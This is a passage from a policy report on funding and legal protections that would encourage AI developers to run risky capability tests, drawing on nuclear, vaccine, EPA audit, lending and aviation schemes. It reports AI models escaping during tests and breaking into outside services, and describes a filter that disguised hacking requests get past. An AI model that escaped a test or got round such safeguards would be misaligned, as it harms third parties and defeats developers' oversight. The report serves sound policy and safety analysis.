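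Of the four schemes, this one provides the best evidence that cover made a difference. The companies had a product ready but withheld it until the law changed. They may have been bargaining, and might eventually have released it anyway, but the government had little time to find out. The designer of an AI fund could look for similar evidence, such as a developer that has built a test but will not run it until someone signs the indemnity.

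The vaccine programme is also a warning. The indemnity led companies to supply a vaccine that did more harm than good, because the expected pandemic never came. The insurers, who had refused to take part, were right to expect many claims.

### Paying for damage to an outside company

Suppose an AI model escapes during a hacking test and disables the servers of a company that hosts websites. Repairs and the investigation cost $40 million. The host's customers lose $220 million in sales while their websites are down. The developer has agreed to pay the first $100 million of any loss, and the fund will pay up to $120 million above that.

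The fund's designers must first decide which of these losses to cover. A scheme that covered only physical injury and property damage, as many liability policies do, would miss most of the harm here. American courts often refuse to let people sue a stranger for lost income alone when none of their property has been damaged. If that rule applied, the developer would owe perhaps $40 million, and a fund limited to injury and property damage would pay nothing. The fund needs to cover at least whatever the developer could legally owe, because that is the loss that deters it from testing. Compensating customers who have no legal claim would not make the developer more willing to test, but it might be a fair condition for using public money.

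*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over what counts as an "AI incident" for insurance. A testing fund can avoid some of them by covering only named runs with a recorded start and finish. The fund still needs proof that a later loss came from one of those runs. If someone uses stolen passwords six months after a test, the host will need the test's logs to show where the thief got them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends that insurers require detailed records of an AI agent's inputs, outputs and use of tools, and a fund could refuse to cover any run without them. The fund should also allow late claims, since a victim may not discover a theft until long after the cover ends.

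People who did not agree to the test should have first claim on the money. The developer, the outside evaluator and the cloud company that runs the test can waive claims against each other, as launch companies do, and insure their own equipment. The web host cannot join such an agreement because nobody knows in advance that it will be the victim. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, make a similar point about AI liability in general, that contracts can divide risk efficiently between developers and their customers but not between developers and strangers. Whether the host is American should not matter either, because a model can reach a server in another country as easily as a nearby one.

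The four schemes give different answers to the remaining choices:

| Scheme | Must victims prove fault? | Where the money comes from | What happens above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plants | Not after a major accident | Insurance, then payments that owners make after an accident | Congress decides |
| Rocket launches | Depends on ordinary liability law | Insurance, then public money if Congress approves it | The launch company pays |
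| SAFETY Act | Depends on the claim, and certification adds a defence | The seller's insurance | Victims go unpaid |
| Swine flu vaccine | At first yes, but later not for Guillain-Barré syndrome | Public money | There was no limit |

The fund should compensate the host without requiring proof of fault, because the host had no part in the test and would find it hard to prove what went wrong inside another company's laboratory. The fund could pay once the host shows that the test caused the damage. It could then recover the money from the developer if the developer had broken the agreed precautions, much as the government could recover from a negligent vaccine manufacturer. This would also preserve some of the developer's reason to take care. The fund should pay the whole claim, including the first $100 million that the developer owes, and then bill the developer for that share. This protects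 victims if a small developer runs out of money.

A promise to pay can cover far more than a fund could hold in cash. Under the U.S. Code, the government promises to cover up to $15 billion of art in international exhibitions at any one time. It does not cover the first $15,000 to $500,000 of losses, depending on the exhibition's value, according to PolicyRisk. Museums can rely on the promise because the law already commits the government to it. The promise to launch companies is weaker because it depends on a vote after the accident.

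A promise that depends on a future vote in Congress would do little to reassure an AI developer that fears a single huge claim. American agencies generally cannot make open-ended promises to pay money that Congress has not provided, so the fund would need either cash or a specific law authorising such promises. Developers could contribute bank guarantees, as in the nuclear scheme, and keep the use of their cash until an accident happened.

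In the example, the claims exceed the available money by $40 million. If the law capped the developer's liability and every claim were cut by the same proportion, the host and its customers would receive about 85 cents for each dollar lost. If the fund instead paid claims as they arrived, the last claimants might get nothing. The nuclear scheme guards against this by requiring a court to approve a plan for sharing the money once payments pass 15% of the total.

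The launch scheme's approach is better for victims, because the developer would owe the missing $40 million. It should also be acceptable to the developer described earlier, which will accept up to a 1% chance of losing more than $100 million. That developer needs the fund to be large enough that claims of more than $220 million seem less than 1% likely, but it does not need a legal cap on what it owes. A developer that will not accept even a tiny chance of ruin would want a cap, but the public would then bear the worst losses for a company that profits from the model.

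Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, are more favourable to caps. They suggest AI developers could accept federal certification of their safety practices in return for limited liability, on the model of Price-Anderson, though they acknowledge that a cap does not limit the harm itself. Weil and Arnold think broad protection from liability is risky while nobody knows how dangerous AI is or which precautions work. They also warn that developers would have much less reason to take any precaution the law did not specifically require. Their objection applies much less to a fund that pays victims and leaves the developer liable for the rest.

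### Losses that private insurers will not carry

Recent work on AI insurance mostly concerns disasters far larger than this. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* treats losses above $50 billion, such as those from a major biological attack or the collapse of essential infrastructure, as almost uninsurable in conventional markets. It discusses four ways to cover what ordinary insurers will not.

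The most promising option is a mutual insurer owned by the developers, as Trout, Kvist and Dattani have proposed. The nuclear industry already has such a mutual for damage to its own plants. But an AI mutual would have far fewer members than the nuclear pool. If six developers had to match the reactor owners' $15 billion, each would owe $2.5 billion after a single accident, and a disaster that hurt the whole industry could leave several of them unable to pay.

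Developers could also raise money by selling catastrophe bonds. Investors receive high interest, but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. The money is held from the start, so victims do not depend on anyone's promise to pay. However, the high interest makes these bonds expensive, and they provide only about 0.5% of the cover in the cyber insurance market. They would also be hard to sell for an untried test, because the developer knows much more about the danger than investors do.

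Another option is to change who is liable. If one developer could not pay in full for a catastrophe, the law could make other developers cover the rest, as reactor owners do for each other. It could also make the developer the only company that victims can sue, so that its suppliers would not need to insure against the same loss. Scholars disagree about whether to limit punitive damages. Limiting them would make AI risks easier to insure, but Weil wants to expand them so that developers pay for near misses that could have been catastrophes.

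Finally, the government could promise in advance to pay losses above a certain level. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that the government would probably have to rescue victims or the industry after a major disaster anyway, and that by committing early it could demand premiums and better security in return. The design of the promise matters, because Price-Anderson has brought the government a small net income, while the federal terrorism insurance programme that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001 is a straightforward subsidy, and there is some evidence that it has made policyholders less careful.

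*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* adds an international example. Under the Paris Convention on nuclear liability, an operator's insurance provides at least €700 million, the country where the plant is provides at least €500 million, and the member countries together provide at least €300 million. A similar arrangement might suit AI accidents that cross borders, but governments would first have to agree on which accidents it would cover.

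A testing fund would need little of this for an accident like the Hugging Face break-in, whose costs so far seem small enough for the developer to pay. A mutual could cover larger accidents if its members agreed to include testing in their policies. Public money would then be needed only for losses too large for the members to share, and the government could refuse to cover a test until the mutual's engineers had approved it.

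## Protecting test results and reputation

A fund that pays for accidents does little to help a developer that fears what a test will reveal, as in the laboratory trial of biological assistance. Polluting companies, lenders and aircraft operators have similar fears about finding their own mistakes. Their regulators have tried reducing penalties, keeping results out of court and concealing who made a report.

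### Lower penalties for polluters that report themselves

In the 1990s, the brewer Coors examined its Colorado plant and found that spilled beer was giving off illegal amounts of ethanol. Coors told the state, which sought more than $1 million in fines for a problem the state would never have found by itself. Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues explain in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2002) that cases like this led companies to demand protection.

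The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) responded in 1995 with its Audit Policy. An environmental fine usually has two parts, one for the seriousness of the violation and one to take back what the company saved by breaking the rules. EPA can still collect the savings, but it waives the rest if the company meets nine conditions:

- It found the violation through an audit or another systematic programme.
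- No law required the monitoring that uncovered the violation.
- It told EPA in writing within 21 days.
- It did so before a regulator would probably have found out anyway.
- It corrected the violation, in most cases within 60 days.
- It took steps to prevent a recurrence.
- It had not committed a similar violation at the same site within three years, or as part of a pattern across several sites within five.
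- The violation did not cause serious harm, create an imminent danger or breach an existing order.
- It cooperated with EPA.

A company that found the violation by chance but meets the other conditions gets a 75% reduction. The 21 days begin when any employee has good reason to think there may be a violation. EPA originally allowed 10 days, but 53 of the first 274 disclosures arrived late, according to FindLaw's *Environmental Law News Bulletin*. EPA extended the deadline in 2000.

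A regulator's promise to reduce or waive fines would be worth less to an AI developer than to a company with an illegal leak. The company fears a fine because it has broken a rule. A developer that discovers its model can break into hospital computer systems has usually broken no rule. It mostly fears private lawsuits, which the regulator's promise would not prevent.

More than 20 American states went further than EPA. Some made environmental audits privileged, some gave companies immunity from penalties for violations they disclosed, and many did both. The National Conference of State Legislatures surveyed 988 factories to find out whether this had made a difference. Stoner and Miller (1999), in *National Conference of State Legislatures Study Finds That State Environmental Audit Laws*, give the results:

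| The state's approach | Factories that audit | Four years earlier | Auditing factories that had ever disclosed a violation they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privilege or immunity law | 78% | 74% | 28% |
| Audit policy without a law | 82% | 76% | 29% |
| Neither | 80% | 73% | 29% |

The laws seem not to have affected auditing or disclosure. In states with such laws, 47% of the factories that did not audit still cited the fear that regulators would use the report against them. Stoner and Miller worked for EPA, which paid for the survey and had long opposed the laws, but the agency did not write the questions or conduct the interviews.

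The survey recorded whether a factory audited, but a factory's managers can audit every year and still avoid checking the one chimney they are worried about. By that measure, an AI developer that runs thousands of tests but refuses to run one would count as a company that tests.

Pfaff and colleagues found that 91.5% of the violations companies disclosed under the federal policy concerned reporting or record-keeping, compared with 17% in EPA's ordinary enforcement cases. Of 600 disclosed violations described in an EPA newsletter, 511 came from the telephone company GTE, which had failed to tell local authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid. The fines EPA proposed before any reduction also suggest that the disclosed violations were less serious. An AI version of the policy might likewise attract many small incidents and few alarming results.

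Companies seem to disclose violations mainly when they expect to be caught. In 1996, the EPA wrote to 22 small steel mills in the Midwest, offering reduced penalties and warning that inspections would start the next year. Twelve disclosed violations. In Missouri, the EPA gave rock-crushing companies three months to come forward, and 45 did, paying an average of about $20,000. Of the companies that ignored the offer, the last to settle paid about $400,000.

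Toffel and Short's working paper *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?* (2007) reviews other research that also found recent inspections and prosecutions make companies more likely to report themselves. This motive may now be weakening because EPA told its staff in December 2025 to put compliance ahead of aggressive enforcement, according to Fish and Walkley's *Client Notice EPA Memorandum* (2026). AI developers have less reason to expect an inspection, particularly of a model that only their own staff use.

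Studies disagree about whether these schemes reduce pollution. Toffel and Short's *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011) finds that companies which disclosed violations and promised to police themselves later complied better. A different version of the paper found strong evidence of improvement only at facilities that already had a clean record. Companies that choose to disclose may also have been about to improve anyway.

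Stafford (2005), in *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?*, followed about 9,500 facilities that handled hazardous waste. A typical facility had an estimated 21% chance of a detected violation in a given year. The federal policy lowered this to 18%, though most of its estimated effects were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. A state privilege law lowered it further, to 15%. But Khanna and Diah (2011), in *Fostering Regulatory Compliance*, studied air pollution by large companies and found that privilege laws were associated with worse compliance and had no clear effect on auditing. The two studies cover different rules and companies, and states that pass privilege laws may differ from other states in ways neither study captures.

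This evidence gives little reason to expect that privilege alone would get companies to run AI tests they have refused to run. Khanna and Diah found that companies facing a greater threat of liability for polluted sites were more likely to audit. If fear of liability generally stopped companies from looking, we would expect the opposite.

### A lender's privilege to test itself

US law bars lenders from discriminating against applicants for reasons such as race. To check its own staff, a bank can send in pairs of testers, one Black and one white, with the same invented finances, and compare the offers they receive. If the Black testers get worse offers, the bank has created evidence against itself.

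The federal rule on this problem, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.15 Incentives for self-testing and self-correction*, makes the results of a bank's voluntary test privileged, along with the data, drafts and any analysis of the results. Government agencies and applicants cannot obtain or use this material in a case under the federal law against credit discrimination. They can still find out that the bank ran a test, when, and by what method. They can also use the bank's ordinary loan files, because the privilege covers only information that those files could not have provided.

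If the test shows that the bank has probably broken the law, the bank keeps the privilege only if it acts on the result. It must identify the likely cause, work out how far the problem extends, and take steps reasonably likely to fix it. It must also compensate any real applicant whom the test identifies as a probable victim, though it doesn't have to search old files for others. If someone disputes whether the bank has done enough, a judge may read the documents in private.

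The bank loses the privilege if it voluntarily shows any part of the results to the public, an applicant or a government agency. It also loses the privilege if it uses the results to defend itself or fails to keep the records needed to show that the privilege applies. Even while the privilege lasts, a court can use the results to set a penalty once the bank has admitted a violation or lost the case. The privilege does not apply to a lawsuit brought only under a state's fair-lending law.

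An AI version would need several changes. Legally required tests do not count as voluntary, so a duty to test would remove the protection from the tests the public most wants. A developer would also lose the protection by warning a government agency about a dangerous result, and the rule should not discourage such warnings. Most lawsuits over AI harm would probably rely on state law, so a privilege limited to one federal law would not cover them.

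The rule against using results as a defence is worth copying, and revealing one test of a capability should also end the privilege for every test of that capability in the same model. Otherwise, a developer could run five similar tests, show the jury the four reassuring ones and keep the fifth privileged.

### Anonymous reports from pilots

The Aviation Safety Reporting System protects individuals. Since 1975, pilots, mechanics, controllers and others have been able to report safety problems, including their own mistakes, to NASA. NASA removes names from the reports and passes on what it learns. It has no power to punish pilots, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which has that power, has agreed not to ask who sent a report.

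The FAA may still learn of a mistake another way, such as from radar. It can then record a violation, but under its *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), it will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence if the mistake was unintentional, the pilot reported it to NASA within 10 days, and the pilot had no violations in the previous five years. Accidents and crimes get no protection, and NASA forwards reports of them to the authorities with the names attached.

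According to NASA's *CALLBACK*, the system has received more than 2.3 million reports, now typically over 10,000 a month, and has sent more than 8,150 safety alerts to organisations that could act on them. These figures do not prove that the system prevents accidents. Toffel and Short cite a 2004 finding by Congress's auditors that the FAA and NASA had no formal programme for measuring its overall effectiveness.

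Anonymous reporting works in aviation because there are so many pilots. If a report said that "a frontier developer" had found a dangerous capability two weeks before a launch, everyone in the industry would know which developer it was. Individual engineers would be easier to keep anonymous, and they could use such a system to report that their company had avoided a test. It would be easier to copy the separation between NASA, which collects the reports, and the FAA, which enforces the rules, by letting developers send bad results to a public testing institute that has no power to fine them.

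### Sandboxes and the AI proposals

A regulatory sandbox lets a company test a product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision. The EU's AI Act provides for sandboxes in which companies can develop and test AI systems, sometimes in real-world conditions, under a plan agreed in advance. If a company follows the plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith, the authorities will not fine it for breaking the AI Act. But the company "shall remain liable" for damage its experiments do to other people, according to the text of Article 57 published by the law firm Hannes Snellman.

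This division is sensible because the regulator gives up its own fines but not a victim's claim. However, it means a sandbox would do little for a developer worried about lawsuits. The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026) notes that companies can use their sandbox records to show that they comply with the Act. The promise about fines would not stop a plaintiff from asking for the same records. The scheme is also new, since the European Commission was still consulting on common rules for it in December 2025. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) cites a World Bank warning, based on financial technology sandboxes, that paperwork and a lack of resources can outweigh the benefits.

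The term "safe harbour" appears in three AI proposals, each of which protects a different party. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues propose that developers promise not to sue or suspend outside researchers who act in good faith. Developers' rules against misuse often cover safety research too, so researchers who test a model for dangerous behaviour may lose access to it or face legal threats. The proposal would give developers no protection in court.

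Brundage and colleagues extend this idea to professional auditors, who might otherwise turn down the riskiest models. An auditor's fee is small compared with the sums at stake, and a developer could sue if its share price fell after an honest report. To qualify for protection, auditors and researchers would have to disclose problems responsibly, avoid misusing sensitive information and obey other laws. Developers could offer most of this protection by contract, without waiting for legislation. Evaluators who are safe from lawsuits can write franker reports, but this may make nervous developers even less willing to commission them.

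Only Ball's proposal would protect the developer itself, by shielding certified developers from lawsuits over users' misuse. It would not do the fund's main job, which is to cover harm to outsiders from a model that escapes during testing. Ball thinks the developer probably should be liable for that harm.

Ball's proposal would reduce the fear of bad results, though, because victims of misuse could not sue the developer and so could not use a test report to win compensation. A developer would lose this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and a report it had ignored would be good evidence of recklessness. A developer that found a danger would therefore have much more to fear if it did nothing about it.

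Under this protection, victims of a developer that was merely careless would get nothing from it. Ball suggests milder versions. The protection could stop at a certain size of harm, such as $500 million in property damage, or the court could presume that a certified developer took reasonable care and let the victim try to prove otherwise. These versions leave victims with more of their rights but give developers less reason to join.

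### What a fund can do about reputation

A fund can pay for lawyers, for notifying people whose data a model exposed, and for repairing damaged systems, but it can't restore trust. It also shouldn't compensate a developer for customers who leave after a bad result, because nobody could tell how many left for that reason, and some of them may have been right to leave.

Research on share prices suggests that the damage to a company's reputation depends on who was harmed. Stafford cites a 1996 study which found that companies lose market value when the EPA takes action against them. Part of that loss is the expected fine. In 2005, the economist Jonathan Karpoff and two co-authors found that companies' losses after environmental violations were about as large as their legal penalties, so little of the loss seems to come from lost trust. But in 2008, Karpoff and other co-authors found that when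 companies had falsified their accounts, the damage to their reputation was more than seven times the legal penalties.

A likely explanation is that pollution mostly harms strangers, whereas false accounts mislead investors, who can take their money elsewhere. If AI follows this pattern, a developer would lose few customers over a test showing that its model could help attack a water company. It could lose many over a test showing that the model leaks customers' files, or over evidence that it had lied about a result. The analogy is imperfect because a dangerous capability might also bring new regulation, which would worry investors too.

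One way developers and regulators could limit unfair damage to reputation is to pool test results. An independent body could publish, for example, that 7 of the 40 hacking tests run in the past six months had found a serious capability, without naming the developers. This would help other developers estimate their own risks, but outsiders could often guess who was involved, and customers would not know which model to avoid. Voluntary reports are also a poor basis for such figures, since nobody knows how many cases went unreported, and NASA warns in *ASRS Database Online* that it does not verify the aviation safety reports it receives. A fund could produce better figures by requiring a record of every test it covers, including uneventful ones.

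If all developers published their test results on the same date, one company's bad result would be less likely to get all the press coverage. Customers would also notice if a company published nothing. However, developers would need to report urgent dangers without waiting for the next date, and reporters would still look for the worst result.

A standard reporting format would probably do more good. At present, a developer that describes a problem in detail can look worse than one that describes it vaguely. A count of accidents means little without the number of tests. The three break-ins that Anthropic found in July 2026 came from 141,006 runs, while Mythos 5 affected outsiders in nine of 43 runs at the British institute. The runs were not alike, so comparing even these figures requires knowing what the model could reach and which safeguards were on.

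Brundage and colleagues propose a standard report that states the scope of an audit, anything the auditor could not examine, the conclusions, and how much confidence readers should have in them. The board and some regulators would receive the full report. The public would get a summary, and the auditor would confirm that it was fair. A fund could use the same arrangement for individual tests and require the summary to state how many times the test was run.

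Finally, a developer could report a dangerous result to the government first and the public later. The delay would give the developer time to fix the problem before attackers hear of it. It would also reduce the damage from a half-understood result, because the developer could announce the danger and the remedy together. But officials have their own reasons to speak publicly. The Treasury Secretary, for example, blamed OpenAI's management for the Hugging Face break-in. The confidential period therefore needs legal backing, including a temporary exemption from public-records requests.

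Openness can help a developer's standing with regulators. Toffel and Short found that regulators scrutinised companies less after the companies disclosed violations. In the 2007 version of their paper, the effect was greatest for companies with good records, so a developer should probably start reporting small problems before it has a large one.

### The case against secrecy

The main objection to protecting test results is that it keeps evidence from victims and warnings from the public. EPA's *Audit Privilege and Immunity Laws* says that some of the state laws can hinder investigations and keep people from learning about environmental harm. The objection is more serious for AI because a developer may be the only one who knows what an unreleased model can do.

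A partial answer is to protect the test report but not the underlying facts, as the lending rule does. Victims could learn that a test had taken place and see the user logs from the attack. The developer would also have to keep a copy of the model, so that a victim's experts could repeat the test under court supervision and prove that the model was dangerous. It would be harder to prove that the developer had known this, so victims would often lose their chance of punitive damages. Repeating a test is expensive, so the fund should pay for it when a victim has a plausible claim.

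Secrecy should also have a time limit. The public needs a warning before it is exposed to the danger, but technical details that would help an attacker can wait until someone has fixed the flaw. The report should stay privileged after it is published on the required date, or developers would fear publication as much as the test. The public would get its warning, although it would look odd that people could read the report in the newspaper while a jury could not see it.

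The most important safeguard is to withdraw protection from a developer that ignores a finding. Its effect depends on how much it costs to act. In the earlier liability example, a model has a 20% chance of doing $30 million of harm and otherwise does $2 million, and a safeguard prevents it all. Under strict liability, victims always win with a test report, but only half the time without one. Suppose that a privileged report leaves them where they would be without a test. The developer's average costs, in millions of dollars and leaving out the price of the test, are then:

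| | Safeguard costs $10 million | Safeguard costs $20 million |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Test without privilege | 3.6 | 5.6 |
| Test with unconditional privilege | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| Test with privilege only if the developer acts on the result | 2.8 | 4.8 |

With the cheaper safeguard, privilege raises the developer's gain from testing from $0.2 million to $1 million. It can also help victims, who bear an average of $3.8 million of uncompensated harm if nobody tests, but only $0.8 million if a privileged test leads the developer to buy the safeguard. If the developer would have tested anyway, the privilege costs victims that $0.8 million and gives them no benefit.

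Unconditional privilege is useless with the more expensive safeguard, because a developer that finds a danger would rather pay an expected $15 million in claims than spend $20 million on the safeguard. Conditional privilege would force it to buy the safeguard, but the developer anticipates this and does not test. A payment of just over $1 million for running the test would persuade it to test, and the test is worth $2 million to society. A duty to test would have the same effect without the payment.

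A fund should therefore protect findings only from tests that a developer has refused. The environmental surveys suggest that even then, protection may not change many decisions. Someone other than the developer also has to judge whether the developer has done enough.

### A bad result two weeks before release

Suppose a developer plans to release a model in 14 days. In a hacking test on a closed network, the model, with its safeguards off, breaks into a copy of a hospital's systems in eight of ten runs. The previous model never succeeded. The new one uses an unpublished flaw in software that many real hospitals run. Nothing has escaped and nobody has been hurt, so an indemnity for accidents would pay nothing.

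The deadlines in the existing schemes would be too long. EPA's 21-day deadline would let the developer release the model a week before telling anyone. The aviation system's 10-day deadline would leave only four days to respond before release. A better rule would require the developer to tell a public testing institute in confidence within three days, and always before release. The developer should tell the software's maker at the same time, since hospitals are exposed to the flaw whether or not the model is released. Neither report should waive the developer's privilege.

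The developer adds a filter that blocks hacking requests and asks an outside evaluator to attack it. On day 11, the evaluator reports that one disguised request in ten still gets through. That is poor protection against an attacker who can keep trying, so the developer postpones the release by four weeks to improve the filter and give the software's maker time to fix the flaw.

The fund could reasonably pay the $6 million for extra testing, legal advice and help for the software's maker, but it should not pay for the $80 million in sales lost to the delay. A developer that expected that loss might have refused the test even with its results fully protected, or scheduled it for after the release. If so, only a duty to test before release would have helped.

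When the model comes out, the developer publishes a summary. In it, the developer discloses that the model could break into a hospital network if its own safeguards were removed, and reports how many runs the testers made and how well the new filter worked. The developer withholds the flaw until hospitals have had time to install the repair, but for no longer than 90 days.

A year later, an attacker gets past the filter and shuts down a hospital. The hospital sues, obtains the attacker's logs, and has its own experts test the saved copy of the model. It can argue that the filter was inadequate, but it cannot show the jury the original report, because the developer acted on it. If the developer had released the model on day 14 without a filter, it would have lost the privilege, and the jury would have seen the report, including the date the developer learned of the danger.

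## Setting the size of the fund and its end date

An insurer would normally use past losses to set the size of a fund like this. The testing accidents of 2026 provide very little loss data, so a worked example has to use invented numbers. The example can still show how much money the fund needs, how long it has to last, and which of the missing numbers matter most.

### What the accidents of 2026 cost

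Most of the published figures are for OpenAI's own investigations. In August, OpenAI staff told a security conference that the company had used 3 million hours of AI chip time investigating what its models had done in the Hugging Face break-in. Three experts valued this at $4 million to $15 million, depending on the type of chip. *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) settles on about $7 million. Even that may overstate the extra cost, because OpenAI may have taken the chips from research it had already budgeted for.

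By October, OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day on a wider review of its agents' behaviour (Kitson, *Investigation into AI hacks costs OpenAI over half a million dollars*, 2026). The company had said the review could take months (IANS, *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents*, 2026). At that rate, 200 days would cost more than $100 million. A fund that paid for investigations could spend that much on an accident that did outsiders little damage, so it should leave investigation costs to the developer or set a low, separate cap on them.

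Nobody appears to have published what the accidents cost outsiders. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI had warned more than 100 organisations by 26 September, but many of them may have lost nothing. Not all of the incidents were tests. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) attributes its models' access to Australian government websites to "internal training and evaluation".

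The frequency of accidents is just as uncertain. The accident rates in Anthropic's July review and in the British institute's tests of Mythos 5 differ by a factor of about 10,000, and a designer has no good way to tell which is closer to the rate for the next test.

### Cover for one test

In the invented example, a "test" is an agreed series of runs with a single promise of cover. Each test has a 2% chance of causing a $20 million loss and a 0.2% chance of causing a $200 million loss. The developer estimates the chance of the smaller loss correctly but thinks the chance of the larger one is 1%. Its board refuses any test with more than a 0.5% chance of losing over $110 million, so it refuses this one.

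The fund offers to split any loss into layers (amounts in millions of dollars):

| | If the loss is 20 | If the loss is 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer pays the first 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Fund pays the next 95 | 15 | 95 |
| Developer pays the rest | 0 | 100 |
| Developer's total | 5 | 105 |

The developer can now lose at most $105 million, so the board allows the test. On average, the fund pays:

0.02 × $15 million + 0.002 × $95 million = $0.49 million

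For 200 tests over five years, that comes to $98 million. If the developer is right about the large loss, the average would be $1.25 million per test, or $250 million in all.

About $60 million of the $98 million would cover small losses, which the board was willing to accept anyway. If the fund instead paid only the part of a loss above $110 million, the board would still allow the test, the expected cost of 200 tests would fall to $36 million, and the developer would have more reason to be careful. Covering losses below that level is easier to justify for a small company that would struggle to find $20 million.

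Either version works only if the large loss is no bigger than expected. If the loss were $230 million, the developer would have to pay at least $135 million, and the board would again refuse the test. The fund's limit per test therefore has to be at least the largest loss the developer seriously fears minus the largest loss its board accepts, which is $90 million here.

The board also applies its rule to each test separately. A developer that ran 40 tests in a year would, by its own estimate, have a 33% chance of at least one large loss, even though each test passed the rule. If the board noticed this, it might also set a yearly limit, and the fund would then have to cap what the developer pays in a year.

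### The total limit

Suppose the fund has $400 million in total and uses the lower layer. If losses are independent, meaning an accident in one test doesn't make an accident in another more likely, the chance that claims from 200 tests exceed the limit is about 0.1%. Exceeding the limit would take roughly four large losses and two small ones, but the expected number of large losses is only 0.4.

That figure is only as good as the invented probabilities:

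| Actual risk | Expected claims from 200 tests | Chance that claims exceed $400 million |
|---|---|---|
| As assumed | $98 million | 0.1% |
| Large loss at 1%, as the developer fears | $250 million | 14% |
| Both losses five times as likely as assumed | $490 million | 70% |

The fund also stops being useful once it has less than $90 million left, because it can no longer bring a $200 million loss within the board's limit, so the developer will not start another test. The chance of reaching that point within 200 tests is about 0.8%, eight times the chance of running out.

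If the fund covered only losses above $110 million, $270 million could pay for three large losses. The chance of a fourth is about 0.08%, so this fund would be about as safe as the $400 million one.

### Losses that happen together

Developers may use the same testing software, in which case their losses are not independent. Suppose five of them run tests on a new version with a flaw that lets models reach the internet, and all five suffer the large loss. They claim $95 million each, or $475 million in total, which immediately empties the $400 million fund. If the fund divides its money equally, each developer receives $80 million and has to pay $120 million itself, which is more than its board agreed to risk.

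If losses were independent, the chance of five or more large losses in 200 tests would be only about 1 in 17,000. But a 1% chance of a flaw like this raises the chance of exhausting the fund from 0.1% to about 1.1%. It adds less than $5 million to expected claims, so a designer who looked only at the average would miss the problem.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes several ways one event can cause losses across many AI systems. Three cloud companies provide roughly 60% of the computing that AI agents run on, and three model developers account for over 80% of deployments. A single court ruling can also make many claims more expensive. In the 1980s, unexpected changes in legal doctrine helped bring parts of the American liability insurance market close to collapse. Such a ruling would be a particular problem for a testing fund because it could raise the cost of tests that developers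 had already run.

The same study advises insurers to exclude shared failures that they cannot yet insure. This exclusion would defeat the purpose of a testing fund, because a board cannot know before an accident whether a shared flaw will cause it, and so could not rely on the cover.

It would be better to limit how many covered tests can use one version of the software until an independent engineer has checked it. With $95 million of cover per test, the limit would be four. Every test run on that version should count towards the limit, even if it has finished, because accidents can go unnoticed for months. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that all four incidents took place in June, but OpenAI learned of three of them only in August or September. At 40 tests a year, developers would start about ten more during a three-month delay.

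The fund's rules also have to define what counts as a single loss, because one escape can harm several victims. eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models got into accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face incident. Suppose five victims of one escape lose $40 million each. The fund pays $95 million if that counts as one loss of $200 million, but $175 million, or $35 million per victim, if it counts as five losses.

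Insurers settle this with an aggregation clause, which defines when several losses count as one. A testing fund could treat all the harm from one covered test as one loss. But it should treat a flaw that affects five tests as five losses. Otherwise the five developers would have to share $95 million, and none would have enough.

### How long the learning takes

Cover is no longer necessary once the developer's estimate of the chance of a large loss falls to 0.5%. How soon that happens depends on the developer's starting estimate and how firmly the developer holds it. A beta distribution describes both with two numbers, which can be read as the number of imaginary past tests with a large loss and the number without one.

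A developer with a beta distribution of (1, 99) is as sure of its view as if it had watched 100 tests and seen one large loss. Its estimate is therefore 1 in 100. Each real test adds one to the tally, so after n tests with k large losses, the estimate is:

(1 + k) / (100 + n)

After 100 tests without a large loss, the estimated chance of a large loss per test is exactly 0.5%, and one more test without one brings it below that. Since the true chance is 0.2%, the chance of 101 tests without a large loss is 0.998¹⁰¹, or about 82%. At 40 tests a year, 101 tests take about two and a half years. A single large loss raises the requirement to 301 tests, which take about seven and a half years, so a five-year fund would close before they were finished.

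A developer with a beta distribution of (10, 990) has the same 1% estimate, but holds it as firmly as if it had watched 1,000 tests. It would need to see 1,001 tests without a large loss to change its mind, which would take 25 years. The expected payments over that many tests are about $490 million, more than the fund has, so the fund could run out before then even though the developer's fear was exaggerated.

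The starting estimate matters as much as its firmness:

| Starting estimate | As firm as having watched | Tests needed with no large loss | Tests needed with one large loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | 100 tests | 21 | 221 |
| 1% | 100 tests | 101 | 301 |
| 5% | 100 tests | 901 | 1,101 |
| 1% | 1,000 tests | 1,001 | 1,201 |

A run of good results can also mislead. If the true chance of a large loss were 1% per test, as the developer feared, there would still be a 36% chance of completing 101 tests without one. After such a run, a developer that started at (1, 99) should still think there is a 37% chance that the true risk is above 0.5%. A board that wanted to be 95% sure the risk was below 0.5% would need 499 tests without a large loss.

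All of this assumes that old tests remain informative. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete alone doubled in about four months. If that rate continued for two and a half years, the length would double seven or eight times, so the first tests would provide little information about the last model.

Suppose each test counts in full in its first year, half in the second, a quarter in the third, and so on. At 40 tests a year, the total can never exceed 80 tests' worth of evidence, so a developer that needs 101 would never give up its cover. Reaching 101 would take more than 50 tests a year. So 200 tests could be enough if developers ran them over two years, but not over five.

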